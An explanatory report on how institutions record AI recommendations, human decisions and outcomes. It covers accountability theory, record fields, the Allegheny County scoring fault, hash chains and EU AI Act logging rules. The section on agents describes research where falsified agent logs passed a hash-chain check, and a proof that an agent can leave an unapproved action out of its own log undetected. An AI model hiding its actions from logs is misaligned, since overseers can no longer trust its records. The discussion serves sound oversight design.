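# Recording AI recommendations, human decisions and outcomes for institutional accountability

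## Recommendations, decisions, outcomes and who must answer for them

Public bodies, hospitals, banks and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to advise staff who make decisions about other people. A system might estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, or suggest which welfare claims to investigate, and a judge or an official then decides. For each case, the institution can record what the system suggested, what the person did and what happened afterwards, linked by a single case identifier. Managers and outsiders can consult these records when they ask whether the advice was good, whether the person used it sensibly, and who should answer if things went wrong.

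Ordinary speech often blurs the steps between an AI system's prediction and the outcome of a case, so this report defines each one separately. A *prediction* is an AI system's estimate of a fact or future event, such as a risk score. A *recommendation* is a suggested action. A *decision* is the action, or inaction, of a person with authority over the case. An *override* is a decision that differs from the recommendation. The *outcome* is what happened to the case afterwards, measured in a stated way over a stated period. The terms also apply to AI agents, which are software that can carry out tasks by itself, if a person signs off their actions. The proposed action is then the recommendation, and the sign-off is the decision.

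Official usage is similar. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a non-binding interpretation of the EU's AI Act, treat predictions, recommendations and decisions as separate kinds of output. Their example of a recommendation is a recruitment system suggesting a job candidate for a person to evaluate. If an organisation applies such recommendations automatically, they "become decisions".

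Sometimes a person formally decides but nearly always does what a score implies. In such cases, calling the score a recommendation does not settle who decided in law. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on one in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had passed negative information about a woman to a third party, which then refused her a loan. When she asked for an explanation, SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that its business partners made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse in almost all cases. The CJEU held that where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself a decision under EU data protection law. Otherwise, the agency would have had no duty to explain the score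 to her, and the lender would generally have lacked the information to do so.

### The value choice in a recommendation

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, Albright (2025) describes a recommendation as the result of a "normative mapping" from predictions to actions. Somebody has to decide how high a risk must be before it warrants action, and the same prediction can support many different recommendations.

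Medicine supplies the arithmetic. Suppose that a model gives a patient a probability *p* of having a disease, and that the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 30 in every 100 patients with a score of 30% turn out to have it. Treating a sick patient brings a benefit *B*. Treating a healthy one does harm *C*. Treatment is worthwhile on average when *p* × *B* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *C*, which rearranges to:

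*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*)

Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, apply this rule to a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. They put the harm of a needless operation at 5 and the benefit of catching a cancer at 80, on a scale based on the percentage of patients who die or fall severely ill. The cut-off is then 5/85, or about 6%. In the same data, a cut-off of 31% misclassifies the fewest patients, but it treats a missed cancer and a needless operation as equally bad, which is not a neutral choice. Moving from 6% to 31% lowers the share of cancers caught from 98% to 88%, and raises the share of benign tumours correctly cleared from 61% to 85%. No one can tell from the data alone which cut-off is better.

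The weighing of benefits and harms can also change while the predictions stay the same. In 2015 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, whose guidelines doctors in England and Wales follow, lowered the risk that justifies an urgent cancer referral from 5% to 3%. As Nicholson, Funston and colleagues (2025) explain in *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?*, the change rested on a clinical consensus that balanced earlier diagnosis against overburdening the health service and causing needless anxiety. A patient with a 4% risk would meet the new threshold but not the old one.

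Who makes this choice varies. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a hospital programme in which the clinical team picks a threshold after seeing how many alerts each of several options would produce and how accurate those alerts would be. In Kentucky, the state legislature chose. A threshold for recommendations also has to allow for how people respond to them. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) shows mathematically that the best threshold for a recommendation is not generally the best one for an automatic decision. If people follow one kind of recommendation too readily, the designer should make the system issue it less often. An official who accepts a recommendation therefore accepts someone else's judgement about which harms are worse, and perhaps someone else's guess about how officials behave.

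### An invented benefits office

A fictional benefits office has 1,000 claims to deal with, and an AI system recommends investigating 200 of them for possible overpayment. An official investigates 150 of those and 30 others that the system did not flag.

| AI recommendation | Official's decision | Claims | Overpayments found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | 150 | 60 |
| Investigate | Do not investigate | 50 | Unknown: nobody checked |
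| Do not investigate | Investigate | 30 | 6 |
| Do not investigate | Do not investigate | 770 | Unknown: nobody checked |

The official investigates 180 claims and finds 66 overpayments. Overpayments turn up in 40% of the claims that both the official and the system chose, and in 20% of those that only the official chose. The office has no outcomes for the other 820 claims. The 50 of these that the system chose and the official dismissed may include many overpayments or none.

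The official overrode the system on 80 claims, 50 that it had flagged and 30 that it had not. The *agreement rate*, the share of cases in which the decision matches the recommendation, is 920 out of 1,000, or 92%. That figure counts the 800 unflagged claims as recommendations to leave them alone. Among the 200 flagged claims, the official agreed with the system 75% of the time.

"Outcome" here means only whether an investigation found an overpayment. The table has no column for an investigation's other consequences, such as delaying rent money for a claimant whose claim was correct.

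### Actors and forums

Much writing on AI accountability takes its basic model from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he treats accountability as a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum*. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and reach a judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

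The definition excludes transparency alone, because an institution can publish its data without any particular body examining it. It also excludes reports that an agency may issue or withhold as it likes, because they involve no obligation. Bovens requires the possibility of consequences, since without it the actor is merely supplying information. The consequences need not be formal sanctions or come from the forum itself. For example, an ombudsman can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to put pressure on a minister. On this model, a linked record is raw material for an account. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) applies the model to AI, where a record supports accountability to the extent that it helps an actor give an account to a forum.

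Bovens lists at least five kinds of forum that a public body may face: political ones such as parliaments and voters, courts, auditors and inspectors, professional peers, and interest groups or clients. They ask for different information and judge by different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A court might ask whether the benefits office treated one claimant lawfully, while an auditor might ask whether 180 investigations were worth the money.

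The affected person's place in this model is less clear. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public as a third party, alongside the actors and the regulators who serve as their forum. Cooper and colleagues (2022) argue in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that a person harmed by blameworthy action almost always becomes a member of the forum, with the power to demand explanations. Their version suits the benefits office better because a claimant may want an answer without going to court or a regulator.

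It can be hard to identify the actor who must answer for a decision when many people contributed to it, which is known as the problem of many hands. One company, the *provider*, supplied the AI system, and the benefits office, the *deployer*, uses it. Somebody set the cut-off, a manager set the caseload, and the official made the decision. The AI system does not count as an actor, and *Follow the Norm* (2026) counts the habit of attributing moral agency to AI systems among the barriers to accountability.

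Bovens describes four ways for a forum to proceed. It can hold to account the whole organisation, the person at the top, any member on behalf of all, or each individual for their own contribution. If it holds the organisation to account, it doesn't have to establish who did what. Bovens considers individual accountability much the fairest for sanctions, but it requires knowing what each person did, so the design of the record matters. If a file names the official but doesn't show who chose the cut-off, the forum can easily blame the official but will struggle to identify anyone else responsible.

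### One case and thousands

A forum may ask about a single case or about a pattern across many, and evidence that settles one question may be useless for the other. Of the 150 claims that both the system and the official picked, 90 were correct. One of those 90 claimants might reasonably ask why the office investigated her, whether anyone read her file and whether the facts in it were right. But the fact that her claim was correct does not show that the decision to investigate it was a mistake. If four in ten claims of that kind contain an overpayment, the office will investigate six correct claims for every four overpaid ones even when everybody does their job well. Only a large number of cases can show whether the figure is four in ten and whether it holds for every group of claimants.

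Ho, Marcus and Ray (2022) point out in *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* that appeals, which are pursued one case at a time, leave many errors undetected when agencies err "wholesale". The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, urged agencies to adopt statistical quality assurance as early as 1973. It did so again in December 2021, and included random sampling of decisions among the options. Automation strengthens the case for statistical quality assurance because, as Citron observes in *Technological Due Process*, automated systems combine decisions about individuals with rule-making. For example, changing a risk threshold can alter the advice on every claim in the queue.

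Courts do sometimes work at both levels. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* argues that federal judges who see large numbers of appeals can spot entrenched problems in an agency and press it to fix them. But judges see only the decisions that people appeal. People whose overpayments went unnoticed are unlikely to appeal, so judges would see almost none of the 820 unchecked claims.

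Statistical review can also fail. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals selected draft decisions at random for a team of attorneys to check and correct. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues tested the programme with data on more than 500,000 cases and found that the selected cases fared no better than the rest. They conclude that the Board used the programme to placate Congress and other overseers with an appearance of accuracy. In Bovens's terms, these overseers were a forum that received information but did not question it hard enough.

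Individual cases still matter, because good average performance does little for a claimant whose own decision was wrong. In *Binary Governance*, Kaminski (2019) argues that only individual rights can fully address concerns about dignity and about whether the reasoning behind a decision was legitimate, but that error and bias also call for regulation of the whole system.

### Five views of what to record

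People who agree that institutions should answer for AI-assisted decisions still disagree about what a record should chiefly capture. Some would start with system logs, which an AI system generates automatically about its own operation, because they do not depend on a busy official remembering to write something down. Many administrative lawyers would put the official's reasons first because, as *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) recounts, courts review agencies on a record of the information they considered, the alternatives they evaluated and why they chose as they did. Others would judge decisions by their measured outcomes, because a decision can be wrong even when the reasons for it are adequate, a distinction that Brandes (2026) draws from the case law in *Record Sufficiency*. A fourth group thinks outcomes mean little until the institution has written an outcome statement,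 which sets out in advance the results it intends, for whom, by when and at what acceptable cost. Sceptics expect records to shift blame between the people who designed the advice and the people who signed the decision, and to change the work itself as staff learn what the record will show.

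## What a record of an AI-assisted decision contains

Whichever of these five views an institution prefers, it must decide what to record for each case. The table shows a complete linked record for one claim at the invented benefits office. An official dealt with the claim on 3 March 2026, and the office added the outcome three weeks later.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Case identifier | Claim 417 | Which entries belong together? |
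| Time | 3 March 2026, 09:12 | What could anyone have known by then? |
| Model and configuration version | Overpayment model 2.3, settings 14 | Which system gave the advice? |
| Inputs as they stood | Declared pay £640 a month; employer-reported pay £910 | What facts did the system use? |
| Output computed | 41% chance of an overpayment | What was the prediction? |
| Threshold applied | 30%, set by the head of compliance on 6 January | How did the prediction become a recommendation? |
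| Output displayed | "Investigate: high risk", with no percentage | What did the official see? |
| Person and authority | Official 22, who may open or refuse an investigation alone | Who decided, and what else could they have done? |
| Provisional view | "Do not investigate", entered at 09:10 | What did the official think before seeing the advice? |
| Decision | Investigate, 09:31 | What did the official do? |
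| Reason | "Employer reports £270 a month more than she declared. Nothing on file explains it." | Why? |
| Later review | Team leader, 5 March: the mismatch justified an investigation | Did anyone check? |
| Outcome | No overpayment: the employer had reported another worker's pay. Payments stopped for 21 days | What happened? |
| Outcome date | 24 March 2026 | When did the office find out? |
| Outcome status | Observed (other codes: pending, not observable) | Could the office have seen an outcome at all? |

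Claim 417 is one of the 90 that the system and the official both picked and that turned out to be correct.

### What the system received and showed

Without a *case identifier*, the office could not reliably match its lists of recommendations, decisions and overpayments. It could count how many claims the system flagged and how many the official investigated, but not work out the agreement rate.

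Recording the *time* of a decision helps a reader work out what anyone could have known at that point. Brandes also wants the record to show when it was written, and describes a software check that by default flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision. A late record may be honest, but a reader can't tell it from a rationalisation. The check is easy to defeat, as Brandes accepts, because a person who writes the record late can enter an earlier time.

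The *model and configuration version* identifies the system that produced the recommendation. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version was live at the time, with which settings, and who approved it. They observe that such details are often scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads. If model 2.3 turns out to have a fault, the benefits office can also use the version number to list every claimant it scored. Where several systems contribute to one recommendation, *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) recommends a field that names them and explains how the institution combined their outputs, since separate logs would lose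 that information.

The record needs the *inputs as they stood*, even though the office already has claimants' details in a database, because those details can change. Suppose the employer corrected its report on 20 March. An official who opened claim 417 in April would find pay of £640 from both sources and no sign of a mismatch. Running the model again might now give 6%, and the recommendation to investigate would look inexplicable.

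Copying every input into the record preserves what the system was given, but it means storing a lot of personal data twice. *ClinGuard* (2026), a design for AI agents that coordinate medical care, includes fields for pointers to the patient's data and for a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the system's input. A reviewer can use the hash to check whether the data have changed, but cannot recover the original data from it.

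The *output computed* and the *output displayed* need separate fields because software often alters a prediction before displaying it. For claim 417, the model computed 41% and the official saw "high risk". The percentage meant that the claim was more likely to be correct than not, and a forum that asks whether she relied too heavily on the advice should know that she never saw it. *DealsFlow* (2026), a system that screens start-ups for venture capital investors, stores its scores from before and after each "guardrail" that adjusts them. Cobbe, Lee and Singh's *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), which sets out what to record at each stage of an automated process, also covers how a system presented information to its users.

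The *threshold applied* belongs in each case's record because it can change while the predictions stay the same, as with the cancer referral guideline. The model's version number alone would not show such a change.

### What the official did

A staff number shows who made the decision, and the *authority* entry shows what else that person could have done. If official 22 had needed a manager's permission to dismiss a flag, her decision to investigate would be weaker evidence that she agreed with the flag.

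In some designs, the official records a *provisional view* before seeing the AI's recommendation. Without one, a reader can't tell whether an official who investigated a flagged claim reached that conclusion alone or deferred to the system. Official 22 first meant to leave claim 417 alone and changed her mind within 21 minutes, so the advice probably made a difference. But the extra step takes time in every case. Staff in a hurry may type anything to get past the screen, and those who take it seriously may become reluctant to abandon a view they have just put in writing.

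The *decision* field has to include decisions not to act. If the system logged only investigations, the 50 flagged claims that the official dismissed would look the same as flagged claims that nobody had opened.

The *reason* shows which facts the official relied on, and it may be the only evidence that she looked at the file. *DealsFlow* requires a written justification when someone overrides a recommendation, and stores it with the person's identity and the time. If the benefits office required reasons only for overrides, it would have no recorded reason for 92% of its decisions, including the one on claim 417.

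A required field can still be filled in badly or left empty. Brandes ran a standard structural check on 164 damaged versions of three invented decision records. The check rejected all 51 versions that lacked a required section but accepted the rest, including 60 in which a field was present but empty. Real records can also leave out the reasoning. EU law requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict a user's content, and Brandes examined 25 published statements from 25 platforms. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the cited rule applied to the content, and under a stricter reading the number was 24.

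*Later review* shows whether a second person checked the decision and what they concluded. If the team leader had reversed the decision, the record should have kept both the original decision and the reversal, because otherwise nobody could count how often review changes decisions.

Brandes would add two fields that the table lacks. The first states what the decision does not establish. For example, a caseworker who reads "high risk" on claim 417 a year later might think the claimant had cheated, when the label meant only that the model's estimate had passed 30%. The second tells the affected person where and on what grounds they can challenge the decision. Brandes justifies each field by asking whether a reader could still explain the decision, know its limits, repeat it and contest it if only that field were removed.

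### What happened afterwards

An *outcome* needs a date because some results take longer to arrive than others. If the office had counted overpayments on 10 March, claim 417 would still have been pending, so counting it as correct or as overpaid would have been a guess.

A blank outcome field can mean that the investigation is still going on, that somebody forgot to fill it in, or that nobody ever investigated. Nobody investigated 820 of the office's 1,000 claims, and these need their own code, such as "not observable". An analyst who reads the blanks as "no overpayment" would conclude, without evidence, that the official was right about all 50 flagged claims she dismissed.

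The office should add the outcome as a new entry and leave the original unchanged. An investigator who corrected the employer's figure in the original record of claim 417 would erase the mismatch that led to the investigation. The office can also add corrections as dated entries that point to the mistake. If a tribunal later disagrees with the investigator, its ruling becomes another entry, and a reader can follow what the office believed at each stage.

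Overwriting also makes manipulation easier, because a database that keeps only the latest values doesn't show that data was changed and later changed back. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, and one described colleagues who made mass changes to data to meet their performance targets, then reversed them after the audit.

### Automatic and manual entries

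Much of the record for claim 417 can be logged automatically by the software, as EU law will require of high-risk systems. This part covers the time, the version, the inputs and the outputs. A person has to type the provisional view, the reason and the review. Chappidi and colleagues call the automatic logging passive capture and the manual entry active capture. In their survey, 87% of respondents said their organisation recorded information about its system automatically, and 47% said it still kept some records by hand.

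They also distinguish records *from* a system, which describe how it ran, from records *about* it, which cover how people commissioned, built and tested it. The 41% on claim 417 is a record from the system. The minutes of the 6 January meeting where the head of compliance chose a 30% threshold are a record about it, and they apply to thousands of claims. The case record needs only a reference to the minutes, but without them nobody could find out why the threshold was 30%.

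Records about a system often describe what should happen. Staff guidance at the benefits office may tell officials to read the whole file before they decide, but it does not show that official 22 did so. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* calls for recording what actually occurs, because daily practice tends to drift from written procedure. It also warns against recording everything. Storage costs money, personal data can leak, and a reviewer with too much material may miss what matters.

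### A scoring fault in Allegheny County

An accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed how important it can be to keep a record of the output that staff saw. In August 2016 the county gave its child welfare hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which calls to investigate. One model scored each child's chance of being removed from home, another scored the chance of another call to the hotline, and the screen showed the highest score that any child received from either model. If a child scored 18 or more for removal, the call became a "mandatory screen-in", which a worker could turn down only with a supervisor's approval.

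For some time, a software fault made database queries wrongly return zeros for some facts about families, so some calls showed the wrong score, though usually one close to the correct score. The county disclosed the problem. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used it to test whether people go along with wrong scores in real cases, which no researcher could ethically arrange on purpose. They recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score on the screen and the worker's decision.

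Their data ran from January 2015 to December 2017. They left out calls without a score, calls that the rules required the county to investigate, and calls linked to open investigations. That left 11,802 calls, with 27,575 records of individual children.

Workers responded to the tool by changing which calls they investigated, although the overall share stayed at about 45%. Among calls whose correct score would have made investigation "mandatory", the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

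However, the workers did not follow the score blindly. They investigated 66% of the calls that the screen marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it marked by mistake. The difference was larger among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, where workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher than the one displayed and around 30% of the rest. They were less successful with scores that were too high, where investigation rates differed clearly only at the top of the scale.

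The later outcomes suggest that the workers chose well. Among the investigated calls in that middle band, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose displayed score was too low, and for 15% of the others. However, opening a case is itself a decision and doesn't directly measure harm to a child. Calls that workers turned down also had no case-opening outcome.

The figures also don't show that anyone noticed the fault. Workers could still hear the caller and look up the family's history in the original database, and they may have trusted those sources over the score without suspecting that the score was wrong. Written reasons might have shown whether they suspected it. Provisional views would have helped too, because a comparison of the periods before and after August 2016 shows that the tool changed decisions overall, but not which ones.

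The study was possible only because the county had kept the displayed scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues could recalculate the correct scores, but they could not reproduce the fault, so they could not tell what the screen would have shown for calls from before August 2016. If the county had kept only the inputs and the model version, expecting to recompute scores when needed, nobody could have established what the workers saw. The recalculated scores were also imperfect because some facts had changed since the call, such as which adult the file named as the perpetrator, much as the employer's figure changed for claim 417.

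### Detecting changes with a hash chain

A rule against overwriting is worth little if someone with access to the database can quietly break it. A *hash chain* makes such changes detectable. It relies on a hash function, H, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and in practice nobody can find two texts that give the same string. The hash of each entry covers both the entry and the hash before it:

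h(i) = H(record(i), h(i−1))

Take three entries for claim 417:

1. The first holds the recommendation. No entry comes before it, so the software uses an agreed starting value: h(1) = H(recommendation, start).
2. The second holds the decision and the reason: h(2) = H(decision, h(1)).
3. The third holds the outcome: h(3) = H(outcome, h(2)).

Suppose the claimant complains, and a manager adds "I telephoned the employer first" to the official's reason. An auditor who recomputes h(2) from the altered text will get a different string from the stored one. The manager could replace the stored h(2) as well, but h(3) would then fail the check, because the software calculated it from the old h(2). To hide the change, the manager must recalculate every later hash in the log. Ojewale and colleagues have published a small software library that works this way, using the standard SHA-256 function and the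 word "GENESIS" as the starting value.

A manager who controls the whole log can do that recalculation in moments. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that readers still have to trust an organisation that runs its own append-only log. The usual remedy is to give the latest hash to someone outside the organisation. If the benefits office sent it to its auditor every evening, a rewritten chain would not match the auditor's copy. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, lets an operator copy the latest hash to storage that nobody can rewrite. It also numbers the entries so that gaps show, and it can erase personal details from old entries without breaking the chain.

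Detecting truncation also requires the outside copy. If the manager deletes the last ten entries, the shorter chain that remains is still valid, and only someone who holds a later hash can tell that entries are missing. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log, but replaying alone does not rule out truncation.

A hash chain cannot prove that an entry was true when somebody wrote it. If official 22 had typed a false reason at 09:31, the chain would have preserved it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed this with a coding agent. They added a hash chain to the software that ran the agent and kept its records, then made that software falsify the records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all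 28 runs.

A log cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded in it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this by comparing two possible histories. An agent takes the same approved actions in both, but in one it also takes an unapproved action and leaves it out of its log. The two logs are identical, so anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict on both histories, however carefully the entries are signed and chained.

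A second record kept by a different party can be used to check the first. Dai and colleagues kept their own ledger of what passed between the agent's software and the model, and compared it with the software's records. In one set of tests, this comparison identified 64 of 66 altered records and flagged none of the 84 genuine ones. A similar check may be possible at the benefits office. If another department runs the payment system, its log can confirm that the claimant's payments stopped for 21 days, but not why official 22 thought an investigation worthwhile.

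### Language models and agents

The fields described so far suit a model that turns a fixed list of facts into a number. An auditor who has the inputs and the right version can usually run such a model again and get the same number. A language model that writes advice in prose may produce different wording, or different advice, each time it is given the same request, because such systems commonly choose words partly at random. The office therefore has to keep the exact text the official saw.

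The record also has to include what went into the model's advice. The *prompt* is the instructions and material the model receives, and a small edit to it can change the advice in every case. Ojewale and colleagues propose giving version numbers to prompts, the settings that control how much the answers vary, the document collections the system searches and the tools it can use.

Many systems search for relevant documents and pass them to the model before it answers. *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* (Alu and Oluwadare, 2026) proposes a design, not yet built, that would record the exact section and version of each medical guideline the system used and log every update to the guideline collection. If a benefits assistant failed to mention an exemption, a similar log would show whether the rule was missing from its collection that day or the search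 had overlooked it.

An agent also takes steps of its own, such as querying a database or sending an email, which engineers call *tool calls*. Nobody can predict these from the system's design alone, because they may depend on what the agent finds. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, describe agents that examine one region of a tissue image and then choose where to look next. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) would log every prompt, search, tool call and human decision. FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, guidance from a foundation for open-source software in finance, ties the amount of logging to the stakes. It accepts minimal logging for low-stakes work with human oversight, and asks for a record of prompts, data sources, tool calls and final decisions when the stakes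 are moderate.

Agents' records can have gaps even when nobody tampers with them. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, lost some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. When the model sent several calls in one reply, the program rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection, and the resulting records looked complete. Most of the 365 unaltered records the researchers checked were sound, but 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. In all 16 agent frameworks they audited, the only record of a run came from the software that ran the agent.

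When a person signs off an agent's action, the record has to show exactly what they approved. Zhao describes a firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, a separate server holds an approval that names the recipient and carries a fingerprint of the attachment, and both match what the agent sent. For another, the agent's own log shows that someone clicked to confirm in a chat window, but the server holds no approval. Zhao counts the second email as a breach of the firm's policy, provided the server's log is complete. If an agent proposed to stop the payments on claim 417, the sign-off should likewise cover the claim number, the start date and the text of the letter, because an approval without those details could apply to a different letter.

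People often change a proposal before they accept it. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) includes a sample log in which a person asks an email agent to change the date of an event, and the agent rewrites the message. A record of only the final approval would omit the correction. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) therefore keeps the original draft, the changes, the final version, the reviewer, the reason and the time. An optional flag shows whether the person reworded the proposal or made a different decision. Without the flag, an official who fixes a spelling mistake and one who turns a refusal into an award would both appear to have edited a draft, and the office could not calculate a meaningful agreement rate.

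Many language models produce text that looks like an account of their reasoning. For systems with a significant business impact, FINOS recommends that agents write out their reasoning before each tool call and that the institution log it. It warns that some providers hide part of this text from their customers. Even the complete text may mislead, because an explanation produced after the event may not accurately represent the computation behind a prediction, as Lu and colleagues note. For example, an agent might cite a mismatch in pay when its advice depended on a recent change of address. The office should still keep the explanation if the official read it, since it may have influenced her. To find out whether the pay figure mattered, the office could run the system several times with only that figure changed and see whether the advice changes.

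## The view that automatic system logs should come first

Software can write most of the record for claim 417 automatically. Supporters of this view want an institution to get these logs right before it asks staff to write anything.

Suppose the claimant complains in November 2026, eight months after the office stopped her payments. Official 22 has handled hundreds of claims since then and may not remember this one. If the complaint is about the official, she also has an interest in remembering the decision favourably. The software made its entries on the morning of the decision, before anyone knew there would be a complaint, and the official played no part in making them. It made similar entries for all 1,000 claims, including the 820 that nobody investigated. Each extra entry takes almost no work, while written reasons for 1,000 claims would take 50 hours at three minutes each.

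A log can also preserve evidence before anyone knows that it matters, as the stored hotline scores in Allegheny County did.

### Flight recorders for robots

Larger aircraft began to carry flight data recorders in 1958. In 2017 Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Lab and Marina Jirotka of the University of Oxford argued that robots should carry an equivalent, which they called an "ethical black box". The recorder would help investigators find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and therefore who was responsible.

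Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. Their box records what the robot's sensors detected, the commands its controller sent to the moving parts, and what those parts did. It can also record the robot's decision and the reason for it, but that field is optional. Data flows only from the robot to the box, so that recording cannot change how the robot behaves. Each entry of robot data carries the time from both the box's clock and the robot's, in case they differ. The box must also hold the name and contact details of a person responsible for the robot.

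The comparison with aircraft does not support logging only the AI system. Early flight recorders already stored how the pilots moved the controls, so the equivalent at the benefits office would include the official's decision as well as the model's output.

Accident investigators also use evidence other than automatic logs. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise in which volunteers acted out an accident involving a wearable robot. Other volunteers, playing the investigators, interviewed the wearer and the witnesses and considered their testimony alongside the black box data.

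The comparison is weakest on timing. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), a flight recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, and a car's recorder may keep as little as 30 seconds. Both overwrite their oldest entries, as the ethical black box would. That works for crashes because people notice them immediately. A wrongly refused benefit may cause harm weeks later, and a pattern of wrong refusals may take years to notice.

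Engineers and policymakers often discuss these records under the term *traceability*. Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) examines how AI principles and policy documents from around the world use the term, and defines it broadly. Under this definition, an institution must establish how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose. A system log alone does not meet this requirement, because it does not show why the benefits office chose a 30% threshold.

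### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act will require automatic logging in systems it classes as high-risk. These include stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and AI in products that EU safety law covers, such as medical devices. If the benefits office were in the EU, its overpayment model would probably be classed as high-risk.

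Three provisions divide up the work:

| Provision | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the logs that are under its control |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs that are under its control |

Article 12 concerns what the system must be able to do. As the European Commission's *Article 12* page sets out, the system must be capable of recording events relevant to three purposes:

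- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or may undergo a substantial modification;
- helping the provider to monitor the system once it is on the market;
- helping the deployer to monitor the system in use.

For most systems, the article does not list the fields a log must contain, so the provider of the overpayment model would have to work out which events serve those purposes. The exception is remote biometric identification, which means recognising people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing features such as faces with a database. Logs for these systems must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

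The retention rules for providers and deployers are almost the same. RGPD's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26* page both give a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, with a minimum of six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A longer period may be appropriate for some systems. But if the benefits office reasonably settled on six months, it could have deleted the log for claim 417 before the claimant complained in November.

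Neither the provider nor the office has to keep logs that it does not control. If the provider runs the model on its own servers, the office may hold no logs, and the evidence on one case can be split between the two.

Banks and other financial institutions that already have to keep records under financial services law must keep their AI logs as part of those records. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that the level of detail in such records was never meant for identifying which part of an AI system caused a decision.

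### When the duties begin

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those in products.

The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. The European Commission had proposed making the start date depend on when the standards and other compliance tools were ready. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the European Parliament and the Council of the EU rejected this and chose fixed dates.

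Many systems already in use will have longer to comply or will never have to. For a system on the market or in service before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could therefore keep using a 2026 recruitment tool for years without the logs that the Act requires of newer tools. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design does not change.

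For AI in machinery, the Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into EU machinery law, including on keeping logs, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

### Two draft standards

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* observes that Article 12 requires "a level of traceability" without defining traceability. Two technical standards being drafted should supply more detail. Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a system following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, so its wording can matter nearly as much in practice as that of the Act.

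The international standard is ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. Its European counterpart is prEN 18229-1, the logging part of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international text provides the technical foundations and the European one connects them to the AI Act.

Neither standard is finished. ISO/IEC voted on a draft of its standard between November 2025 and February 2026. The draft reached the final draft stage by June and was still there in early December. CEN, the European standards committee, opened prEN 18229-1 to comments from its members on 28 May 2026 and plans to publish the standard on 30 May 2027. That would give providers of stand-alone systems about six months to apply it, and the text may change before publication.

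The European draft defines an *event* as any change of state or circumstances over time, including an expected change that does not occur. If officials are expected to respond to every flag in the benefits system, a flag that nobody has opened after a week could count as an event. The definition is broad enough to cover an official's decision too, but the draft's examples are changes in sensor readings and other inputs, accuracy, computing load, security and data quality.

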